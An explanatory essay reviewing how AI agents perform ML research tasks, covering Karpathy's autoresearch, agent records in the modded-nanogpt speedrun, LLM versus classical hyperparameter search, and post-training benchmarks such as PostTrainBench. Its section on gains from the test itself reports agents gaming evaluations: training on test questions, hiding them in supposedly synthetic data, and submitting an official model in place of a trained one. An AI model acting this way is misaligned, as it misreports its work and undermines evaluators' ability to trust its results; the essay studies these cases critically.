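These rules affect what is worth changing. The sum in the formula is a language model's ordinary training loss in different units, so the script already trains the network on almost exactly the quantity that decides the score. A new loss could still improve the score, but it is a much less promising idea here than in the Sokoban task, where the supplied objective was poorly suited to learning to solve puzzles. Agents also can't change the training text or the length of a run, which leaves the architecture, the update rule, the run settings and the speed of the code.

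The five-minute limit also favors edits that fit more learning into that time. In *Auto-research*, the blogger adlrocha describes a 10.5-hour session in which the agent lowered bits per byte by 2.8%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which gives the network roughly twice as many weight updates in the same time. The agent also added a ninth layer and changed a constant in the code that tells the network each word's position.

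Halving the batch may be good advice only for very short runs. A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch for a 26-layer model that trained for almost three hours, and that model reached its target sooner. He acknowledges in the project's notes that autoresearch finds the best model for one machine and one time budget.

### The first long run

Karpathy's two-day run used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model. He then applied the roughly 20 successful changes to a 24-layer model in nanochat, the larger project he had cut down to make the autoresearch script. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 on CORE, an average score across 22 tests. OpenAI originally trained GPT-2 for a week. The last row of the table comes from Karpathy's comments on Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

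| Record | Hours | Main change | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | Systems code |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Double the batch size | Run settings |
| 3 March | 2.02 | Different training text | Training data |
| 9 March | 1.80 | The agent's first round | Several |
| Second round | 1.65 | The agent's second round | Settings and architecture |

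Switching the training text to NVIDIA's ClimbMix saved 0.74 hours, over three times as much as the agent's first round. Karpathy also went from 26 layers to 24 for that record, so the new text may not account for the whole saving. He had tried other datasets many times without success before a nanochat user suggested ClimbMix. An agent could not have made this switch in the public version of autoresearch, because the data code is in the file that nobody edits.

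The agent had lowered the loss of a small model. Karpathy used this improvement to shorten the larger model's training by cutting the training text from 9.5 tokens per weight to 8.7, which left the held-out loss just below the previous record's. If the agent's changes did not alter the model's size, the 8% cut in text accounts for most of the 11% reduction in training time, and faster steps account for the rest.

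The 700 experiments were scored on the same held-out text, so some of the gains could be specific to that text. The CORE results are some evidence against this, because the agent was working on loss and not on CORE. The new recipe averaged 0.269 on CORE over five runs, compared with 0.257 over seven runs of the old one. Single runs of the old recipe ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, but the gap between the averages is still unlikely to be due to chance. The changes also worked in a model twice as deep as the one the agent found them on.

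The blog gu-log retells Karpathy's own account of what the agent found. One change, which gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) and a later post both place in this run, concerned attention, which mixes information from earlier words according to how similar they are to the current one:

```
share of word j = exp(c × sim(j)) / Σₖ exp(c × sim(k))
```

Karpathy's code scaled the vectors it compared to a fixed length, which limits how much their similarities can differ, and it had no multiplier c to compensate. Suppose two earlier words have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. They get 60% and 40% of the attention if c is 1, but 98% and 2% if c is 10. Without a multiplier, the network spread its attention too evenly across earlier words, so the agent added one.

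gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* gives two more examples. The network had a table of extra vectors, one for each token, that feed into attention, and Karpathy had forgotten to regularize them, which means to keep them from growing too large. He had also set attention windows, which limit how far back a layer can look, too conservatively.

These three changes show that the distinction between tuning and redesign is a poor guide to how hard a change is to find. The windows were an existing setting with a poor value. Regularization of this kind is usually a decay term in the update rule, as in Lion, so switching it on changes the rule, although most researchers would call its strength a setting. The multiplier changes the network's formula, but it is a single constant. gu-log remarks that a senior engineer would have spotted any of them in a code review, yet Karpathy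 had worked on this code for months without spotting them.

### Two parts borrowed from another project

For the second round, Karpathy added an instruction to `program.md` telling the agent to take inspiration from modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. He reported on Hacker News that the agent did a lot of tuning but also wrote and tested new architecture, some of which helped. He named two parts, the smear gate and the backout skip connection.

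*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the contestants, explains both as they work in modded-nanogpt. In simplified code, with `x[t]` for the vector that represents the word at position t, they come to this:

```
x[t] = x[t] + gate(x[t]) * x[t-1]     # smear, near the input
...                                   # the layers of the network
out  = x_last - b * x_early           # backout, before the prediction
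```

Several attention heads in a typical network learn only to look at the previous word. Attention uses more computation than this requires, because it first compares the current word with every word in its window. The smear gate instead passes a little of the previous word's vector straight to the next position. A small function of the current word sets the amount, which averages about 7% in the trained network.

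Backout lets a network subtract part of what its early layers contributed just before it makes a prediction. Each layer adds its results to a running total, which later layers use as context and the network finally turns into a prediction. These two uses conflict when information that helps later layers work out what a sentence is about interferes with predicting the next word. In modded-nanogpt, the network learned to remove about half of what the first two thirds of the layers had added.

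People invented both parts, and the post credits the core idea of backout to Sebastian Müller. The agent found them, rewrote them for a different codebase and tested which ones still helped. This counts as architecture work under any of the classifications in use, and much human research consists of the same thing, but it doesn't show that the agent could have thought of either part.

Karpathy wrote in the same discussion that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning." The second round fits that description, since the agent made a different kind of edit after one instruction was added. But the first round had already used up many of the easy tuning gains, so the agent might have turned to architecture more often anyway, and Karpathy did not run a second round without the added instruction for comparison.

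The contest itself offers a small comparison between agents and people. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, used Claude Code to help sort all 77 records up to March 2026 by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Four records credit an AI agent together with a person:

| Agent | Change | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Faster communication between GPUs; gates on skip connections | Systems code, architecture |
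| Locus | One fused piece of GPU code to compute the loss | Systems code |
| Aster | Better memory access on the GPU | Systems code |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | Run settings, data schedule |

None of the four agent records introduced a new loss, though Locus's code computes the existing one faster. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, and classified them as imported from elsewhere or adapted. But it found that they look much like a random sample of recent human records. About a third of the records after the first 20 contained an idea invented in the contest. If agents invented ideas at the same rate, four records in a row would still contain none about 20% of the time.

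Most of the contest's progress also came from existing ideas. Training became 31 times faster in total, and METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to invented ones (the factors multiply). An agent that only borrows ideas could therefore contribute a lot, as long as there are ideas left to borrow. METR's count leaves out failed attempts, and the records do not show how closely people directed the four agents.

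Hiverge's gate changed the starting strength of the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, from 1 to 0.18. According to the contestant's post, the network then trains worse at first but ends up better, so an agent that stopped each test too early would have rejected the change.

### Is autoresearch AutoML under a new name?

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered older methods, meaning AutoML, which automates the choice of data, architecture and settings. Kahn reports that Karpathy replied that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison," because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. On Hacker News, Karpathy admitted that he had briefly considered the name "autotune."

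One commenter there made the critics' case more carefully. The commenter granted that the agent can in theory invent new techniques, but argued that a standard optimizer would have found most of the changes it *actually* made much faster, "if properly parameterized." This is a strong case for batch sizes and learning rates, which everyone already knows to tune. But an optimizer can find the best value of the attention multiplier only after someone has noticed that a multiplier is missing and added it to the list of settings to search. Elsewhere in the discussion, an Nvidia employee described several ideas for fixing a training problem, each of which required edits to the core code.

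In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested that case. Their program collected all 14 constants written in capital letters in Karpathy's script, and they chose a range for each by hand. Ten of these settings control the batch size, the learning rates and their schedule, and the weight decay. The other four are the depth, the ratio of width to depth, the size of the attention heads and the pattern of attention windows. Wijaya's classification counts depth as architecture, so even a plain optimizer would be changing the architecture here.

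They compared nine methods. Each had 24 hours of training time, in trials of five minutes, and they repeated every main comparison with three random seeds. Four of the methods are classical:

- Random search draws settings at random.
- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into good and bad ones and estimates how common each value is in either group. It then tries values that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad.
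- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws settings from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess. After each batch of results it moves the center toward the better draws and stretches the cloud in directions that led to improvement.
- SMAC fits a set of decision trees that predict the score from the settings, and uses the predictions to choose the next trial.

Four methods rely on a language model. One agent rewrites the whole script, as in autoresearch. Another sees the same history but can only choose values for the 14 settings. The other two are versions of LLAMBO, in which the language model predicts how well candidate settings will score. The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed.

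The untouched script scores about 0.991 bits per byte, and lower is better. The spread is the standard deviation between seeds.

| Method | Language model | Best score | Spread | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
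| SMAC | none | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, library version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

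For the strongest agent, the data from Ferreira and colleagues do not support their conclusion that classical methods beat language-model agents and that letting the agent edit code narrows the gap without closing it. TPE leads the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002, but with three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019. TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and the Opus agent are tied. CMA-ES ranged from 0.9741 on its best seed, close to the top of the table, to 0.9829 on its worst.

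TPE's lead over random search and over the agent limited to 14 settings is much larger than the noise. That agent did worse than random search and barely improved on the unmodified script. It rarely ran out of memory because it barely varied the settings. On a scale where each setting's range has length 1, its trials had an average spread of 0.035 per setting, compared with 0.196 for TPE. The agent had the fewest memory failures but came last, which is also a problem for the paper's claim that avoiding such failures matters more than searching widely. The limited agent was run only with fairly small models, so its result is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.6 would tune the same 14 settings.

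Ferreira and colleagues required the code-editing agent to begin each reply with a line describing its edit, but they publish no count of those edits by kind. The scores support only a limited inference about what the agent changed. It could redesign the network or the optimizer as well as set all 14 constants, but with Opus 4.6 it did about as well as a method that could only set the constants. So either it redesigned little, or its redesigns only made up for less efficient tuning.

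The conditions discouraged redesign. The agent's instructions were to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from adding complexity, which would discourage additions like the smear gate. The agent also had no tools and could not look anything up, whereas the new architecture in Karpathy's second round came from looking things up. Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

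### A language model as an occasional adviser

Centaur uses CMA-ES to propose settings for each trial. On about 30% of trials, it passes the proposal to a language model, along with the center, width and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best results and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposal and almost always does. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the model chose the settings.

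In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed long attention windows in every layer, a total batch of 133,143 tokens and a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of weights. The language model switched to short windows, which use less memory, and raised the learning rate to 0.3. It also rounded the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. The trial set a new best score. These changes are ordinary tuning, informed by some knowledge of how these networks and GPUs work.

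With Opus 4.6, Centaur has the best average in the main comparison. Its lead over TPE is promising, at a little over two standard errors, but with only three seeds it could be chance. It is also unclear how much the quality of the advice matters. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model chose 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the improvements. When they varied how often Centaur consulted the model, a tiny one with 0.8 billion weights reached 0.9744 by advising on 10% of trials, practically level with Opus 4.6 on 30%, though this was the best of five rates tried, with two seeds. Giving the 27-billion-weight model 80% of the trials made the result much worse, at 0.9902.

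Tuning in autoresearch, then, does not need a language model to control every trial. As a next step, Ferreira and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite the code while a classical optimizer sets the constants.

### Li's 94%

In Li's study of 10,469 experiments, the agents filled in configuration files rather than editing a training script. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 27 days configuring a program that detects collisions in dashcam video. Each file named one of six backbones (large pretrained networks that turn each video frame into numbers), one of five encoders that combine the frames over time, one of four ways to pool the result, one of three losses, and a set of training settings. Li argues that language-model agents do real architecture search, because the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores. This appears to contradict the findings above, but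 choosing an architecture in this study mostly meant choosing from a list somebody else had written.

The variance also reflects the list more than the agents. Li repeated the analysis on a second set of collision videos, for which a random procedure, not an agent, picked all 31 configurations. Architecture again explained most of the variance, 75%. Architecture can dominate the scores even when the choices are random, so a high percentage doesn't show that an agent prefers to work on architecture.

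Most of the effect comes from one item on the list, the backbone V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on video. It reached an average precision of 0.92, while two backbones that process still images reached 0.56 and 0.82. (Average precision measures how reliably a system ranks real collisions above harmless clips, and 1 is perfect.) The agents did well to find V-JEPA 2, but it took them about ten days. After that, the remaining architecture choices made little difference. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance.

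Tuning looks rare in Li's data partly because a separate module did it. The agents proposed three to five configurations per cycle, and an automatic sweep expanded the promising ones to about 25 by varying learning rates and loss settings. Li attributes 7.6% of the completed experiments to such sweeps, but his own figures show that this is too low. The two agents ran 1,683 cycles, so they can have proposed at most 8,415 configurations, and at least 2,054 of the 10,469 experiments (20%) must have come from elsewhere. The prompt also required at least one idea per cycle with a backbone other than V-JEPA 2 and one with an encoder other than the current favorite, so the agents had to keep varying the architecture.

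The records are thin as well. Only 1,337 experiments have configurations that Li could fully parse, and the 94% rests on 838 of them.

The paper gives two sets of scores that must come from different evaluations. The best configuration from more than 10,000 experiments has an average precision of 0.9245. But in the comparison with random search, the agents reach 0.985 within 50 experiments and 0.990 within 500, and random search reaches 0.965 within 50. Li does not explain the difference.

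The comparison with random search itself favors the agents, because random search started with no earlier results. Li starts counting the agents' experiments after the last major bug fix, when they already had the results of more than 7,000 earlier experiments and had identified which backbone worked.

The paper's best evidence of redesign is a single episode near the end. The agents proposed a design that was not on the original list, which ran three backbones side by side and joined their outputs into one longer vector. They tried more than 50 versions of it, and the best ranked tenth overall.

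The form of the task also limited what the agents could notice. For most of the campaign, the bug that disabled the configured loss went unfixed, as did another that made the software average frames regardless of the pooling method specified in the file. The agents kept choosing losses and pooling methods that had no effect. A third bug made the software score 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Humans had to debug the software to find these faults. In the modded-nanogpt contest, by contrast, agents work on the code itself, and METR reports that Station found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled program ignore the attention window setting.

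## What do agents do when told to turn a base model into a useful one?

Karpathy and Chi et al. gave agents a working training program to improve. On PostTrainBench, an agent starts with a base model and no code, so it has to find the training data and write the training program itself. Nearly all agents collect example answers, train the model to imitate them, and spend the rest of their time on the data, its format and the run settings.

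### How post-training works

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, so the resulting base model may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions of the same kind. Post-training is further training that teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which the best agents used on Sokoban. It raises the probability that the model gives to each of the N tokens in a set of example answers:

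```
L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)
```

This is the loss from the film-review script, with the next token in place of the label. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a way to score what the model writes. GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of a group of answers to the same question:

```
advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)
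```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. This often happens with base models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the base models in PostTrainBench get 1.7% of answers right on average. If all the problems were equally hard, 87% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer.

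### Seven tests, four models, ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one of seven tests to improve on, and ten hours on one H100 GPU with internet access. It supplied no starter code, training data or settings. The instructions let agents choose their method but forbade them to train on the test's questions, change the evaluation code, or start from any other model, such as the maker's finished version of the base model. Agents could run the evaluation script as often as they liked and so choose between attempts by their scores on the target test.

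The table shows the March 2026 results in percent, averaged over the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent at the time. "Prompted" means the base models without further training, given a few worked examples in the prompt, and "official" means the finished models their makers released.

| Test | Subject | Untrained | Prompted | Opus 4.6 | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
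| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

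Each test's weight in the average is

```
weight = 1 / (official score − untrained score),   rescaled so that the weights add up to 1
```

With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same 6.2 points to the average.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. In the version of *PostTrainBench* published at ICML, the best agent scored 27.9%. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) used the same 28 pairings of model and test to compare a new harness with much newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The March figures are therefore out of date as a measure of ability, but they come with the most detailed account of what the agents did.

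The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 15.7 points higher than the untrained models, with function calling contributing 5.6 of those points and GPQA 3.8. In function calling, a model has to write a correctly formatted call to a program, with exact arguments. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses but always names an option scores 25% on average. Opus 4.6's trained models averaged 25.5%. The untrained models scored far below chance because many of their answers were not in a form that the grader could read. Nearly all of the improvement on GPQA could therefore have come from better formatting, without any improvement in scientific knowledge.

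Worked examples in the prompt achieve much the same without any training. They raise the untrained models to 18.1%, and Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling. On the other six tests taken together, its trained models did slightly worse than untrained models with examples. (The comparison isn't exact, because those prompts also left out the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply.)

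Agents did beat the official models in a few pairings of model and test. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The agents had to prepare for only one test, while Google and Hugging Face had to produce models that do many things well. Beating the official models on any useful task in ten hours is still impressive, because official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours.

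### What the training scripts contain

Rank and colleagues examined the agents' training scripts across all runs, tests and base models. Every agent used SFT as its main method, and each used one of two ready-made training loops from Hugging Face's libraries. None used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, or KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it did so once, while working on creative writing.

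GRPO was the only reinforcement learning method in the scripts, and only Claude models used it. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all on the four tests in mathematics, science and programming where a script can check the answer. Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its tasks, all in mathematics. The agents always ran GRPO after a round of SFT. They based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, and none trained a separate model to judge answers.

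It's hard to see much benefit from GRPO in the scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.4% on HumanEval, the best of any agent, but its 25.7% on GSM8K and 13.8% on GPQA were well below the scores achieved by putting examples in the prompt, and its overall average was 16.4%. Sonnet 4.6 attempted each pairing only once, and Rank and colleagues do not compare its models before and after the GRPO stage, so GRPO may have helped in some runs and harmed others.

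Agents varied more in which weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small adapter. Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about 66% of its tasks. More than half of Kimi K2.5's scripts used a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen model to four bits per weight. These choices affect memory use and speed, and can affect the result, but they don't change the loss function.

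Most task folders contained several numbered versions of the training script, sometimes as many as ten. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Between versions, agents revised the data preparation, formatting and settings but kept using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rank and colleagues conclude that the agents treated the choice of method as settled and put their effort into data and tuning. The researchers don't count the edits of each kind, so the split between data work and tuning is unknown.

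### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of Opus 4.5 preparing Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, which asks a model to complete Python functions from a description. The agent first listed seven steps and tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a well-known set of programming exercises and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. To keep the test questions out of the training data, the script dropped any example containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval.

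The agent's first training run was set to make two passes through 203,178 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, it was 38% complete and needed nine more hours, which was more than the time left, and it timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and raised the batch size from 4 to 8. This run finished, but the model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file because it also handles images, and downloaded it. The model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

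With 48 minutes left, the agent trained the model again, making two passes over 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. The model solved about 13 more of the 150 problems than before, though the improvement could be partly luck. The whole run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and the agent's language model cost $4.62.

The agent chose a dataset, filtered it, changed its size twice, and changed the batch size and the number of passes over the data. It never changed the loss function. It wasted the most budget by starting a run without estimating how long it would take. A better training method would not have prevented that mistake, but a speed test of a few minutes would have saved more than half of the budget.

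### Gains that came from the test itself

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model read the code of each run and look for test questions in the training data or a forbidden model in the final folder. In their later set of runs, it raised 23 flags across five agents. Most involved test questions, which agents loaded directly, copied into supposedly synthetic examples, or picked up through another dataset. In one case, Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B instead.

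A model that has memorized the answers will score higher even with ordinary SFT, so such a gain reflects a change in what the score measures rather than in the training method. Runs that the judge flagged received the untrained model's score, so the published averages exclude their original scores. The averages may still include inflated scores from runs that the judge missed, and it may also have flagged some runs wrongly.

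Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags in its 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Rank and colleagues see a connection between ability and rule-breaking because the best agent was also the most frequent offender, but the evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags. Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as agents that attempted each pairing once. Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different tests in 28 runs, so its rate was at least as high as Opus 4.6's 14%.

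The function-calling scores need particular care because they contributed so much to the averages. The part of the BFCL dataset labeled "train" holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. The same agent achieved the 89% with Gemma-3-4B. The judge presumably cleared that run, since a flagged run would have scored close to zero.

Cheating is not always easy to distinguish from good practice. The judge's instructions allow an agent to look at the test questions. But Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when Opus 4.6 identified, by number, the function-calling questions its model got wrong and generated training data aimed at those exact failures. A human engineer who finds that a model fails on dates and writes more examples with dates is doing something rather similar. The difference is how closely the new examples follow the test questions.

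### When the task calls for reinforcement learning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, built six tasks on which plain imitation should work less well. The tasks range from training against fixed rules to training in which the model acts in an environment and learns from records of its own attempts as it goes. They tested five agent systems driven by six language models, each with a fixed budget, and recorded every submission and code revision.

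Supervised pipelines dominated here too. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts was the best final route only on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where one agent raised the trained model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. (A revised abstract of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* gives the starting point as 4.85%.) This agent was supposed to use reinforcement learning, but it began with a round of SFT before switching to GRPO, the same order as in the Claude scripts on PostTrainBench. On DeepSearchQA, which tests searching for answers, the improvement was only 2.75 points, which was within the noise.

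ALFWorld suits GRPO well because the game reports success or failure, which makes the reward reliable, and because a model that can already play a little will win some attempts and lose others. The result shows that an agent can build a complete reinforcement learning system when the conditions are right, but this happened rarely. With the same harness, switching to a different language model raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points, and according to the revised abstract, single runs can differ widely.

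### When agents may change only the data

If agents put most of their effort into data, we should know how good they are at it. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this by fixing nearly everything else. An agent submits training examples and a few permitted settings, and the same supervised fine-tuning program trains an adapter for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a base model with 35 billion weights. The agent sees the score and the records of the model's attempts, then revises its data. It cannot submit training code, so it cannot introduce a new loss function. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, generates the worked solutions and tool-use records for every agent.

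Meng and colleagues paired four agents with six tests and gave each pairing 16 hours and $500 for training. The agents were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Test | Untrained model (%) | Best agent (%) | Worst agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 9 | 1 |
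| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 65 | 52 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 53 | 33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1 | 20 | 6 |

The choice of data matters. When the model and training program are held constant, the best and worst agents differ by 8 to 20 points, and in four of the 24 pairings the trained model did worse than the untrained one. In one AIME run, Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts all scored below 15%, half the untrained model's score, and then an attempt with a new dataset scored 55%.

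The agents often used little data. For SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 chose a dataset of 50 records, and the base model's score rose from 12% to 35%. A model can't learn much programming from 50 records, so it probably learned how to work through a repository step by step with the tools provided, using skills it already had. At a higher reasoning effort, the same agent built a dataset of 149 records, and the score reached 52%.

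Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of the 24 pairings (58.33%), and they take this as a sign that agents can learn from feedback. The result gives little support to the view that feedback made the later datasets better, because repeated attempts would produce such a figure even if agents learned nothing. The median search had 4.5 valid attempts. If four or five attempts came in random order, the first would be the best only 20 to 25% of the time, so a later one would beat it in 75 to 80% of searches. The reported figure is lower partly because ties count in favor of the first attempt, and perhaps also because agents try their best idea first.

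The other main figure is that 18 of the 23 searches (78.26%) that went on after reaching their best score ended with a worse attempt. The other five only matched the best. This is weak evidence of failure, because by definition no later attempt could have beaten the best score, and an agent can't know that it has peaked until it has tried something else. The extra attempts also do little damage to the final model, since an agent may submit any of its checkpoints. However, agents on Terminal-Bench spent between $24 and $97 on training after their best attempt.

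Meng and colleagues also had Kimi K2.6 work on another copy of Kimi K2.6, a finished model that already solved 33% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The log shows the kind of work that data research involves:

| Training data | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 records of solved tasks, with the tools' replies missing because of a bug | 8 |
| 300 records built from correct fixes, short | 10 |
| 300 records built from correct fixes, longer, with gentler settings | 21 |
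| 10 of the model's own successful attempts | 16 |
| One tiny example, with almost no training | 22 |
| 300 records again, with the tool calls reformatted | 21 |

The attempt that barely changed the model scored best. Kimi K2.6 had designed it as a sensible test of whether training itself was causing the damage. The result is puzzling because an adapter that does almost nothing should score about 33%. With 100 tasks, chance might explain the 11-point gap, but the way the adapted models were run may also have lowered every score in the table. Either way, none of the datasets produced a measurable improvement, and the rise from 8% to 21% came mostly from undoing damage caused by the agent's own earlier data.

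### Writing a single training task

A score after training says little about any one example in the dataset. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, therefore judged training tasks one at a time, as companies that buy data do. An agent receives a task from an existing benchmark and the records of a target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempting it six times. In 45 minutes it must write one new task that exposes the same weaknesses, complete with a working environment and a program that checks the answer. The score is a product:

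```
score = gate × difficulty × quality
```

The gate is 0 if the task has a disqualifying defect, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers or a problem that only restates the original with new names, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task between one and four times in six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures the share of the target model's known weaknesses that the new task exposes, with full marks at about 60%.

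The difficulty rule makes sense because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves.

Kimi K3 scored highest of the five agents with 0.184, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.177. The agents were good at aiming tasks at the right weaknesses, with quality between 0.70 and 0.97 among the tasks that passed the other two conditions. Scores were low because only 15 to 25% of tasks fell in the required difficulty range. Bad luck in the six attempts explains little of this, since a task that the target model solves half the time would fall in the range in 87.5% of cases.

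When writing tasks for itself, DeepSeek V4 Pro got the difficulty right most often but scored lowest. Only 5 of its 12 tasks at the right difficulty passed the gate. Copying a known task is an easy way to match its difficulty, but the judge rejects copies.

When Luo and colleagues gave Kimi K3 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. An agent can find out how hard a task is only by running the target model on it, and more time lets it test and adjust. Each usable task cost about the same under both limits, $11.88 with 45 minutes and $12.62 with 180. So current agents can write good training tasks, but slowly. Kimi K3 needed about four hours for each usable task under either limit, so an agent with ten hours to train a model would get only two or three. That may be one reason agents on PostTrainBench mostly downloaded existing datasets.

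### Why agents rely on imitation and data

Agents on PostTrainBench focus on data largely because they start with none and can't begin training until they find some. In AI4AI-Bench, where each project came with its own data, only 8.0% of submissions changed it. The contrast suggests that agents are supplying whatever the task leaves out more than following a general preference for working on data.

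Agents choose SFT over reinforcement learning partly because their budget is short. Questions with checkable answers are easy to find, so a lack of data doesn't explain the choice. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares the two approaches on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts. In the supervised method, the model being trained attempts a task, a stronger model continues from there, and the trained model imitates the continuation. This reached 50.4% accuracy in about 3 GPU hours on H100s, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, needed more than 13 from the same starting point. In a setup like this, only SFT would fit into PostTrainBench's ten hours. However, the comparison uses a strong teacher model, and GRPO would need less compute with smaller models or easier questions.

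The agents also didn't act as if time were short. GPT-5.2 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped after two or three hours, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five. When Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, agents often finished well before the tenth hour. An agent with seven hours left could have tried GRPO after its SFT run without losing the first result.

Familiarity fits these facts better. Rank and colleagues point out that SFT is common on the internet and therefore in the agents' training data, and the agents' use of the same two library training loops is consistent with this. The Claude models that went beyond SFT also followed a published recipe, the sequence of SFT and GRPO that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. All agents had the same hardware and time limit, yet Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, and the OpenAI and Google models never used it.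 These differences must come from the models themselves, whether from their training data or from how their makers trained them.

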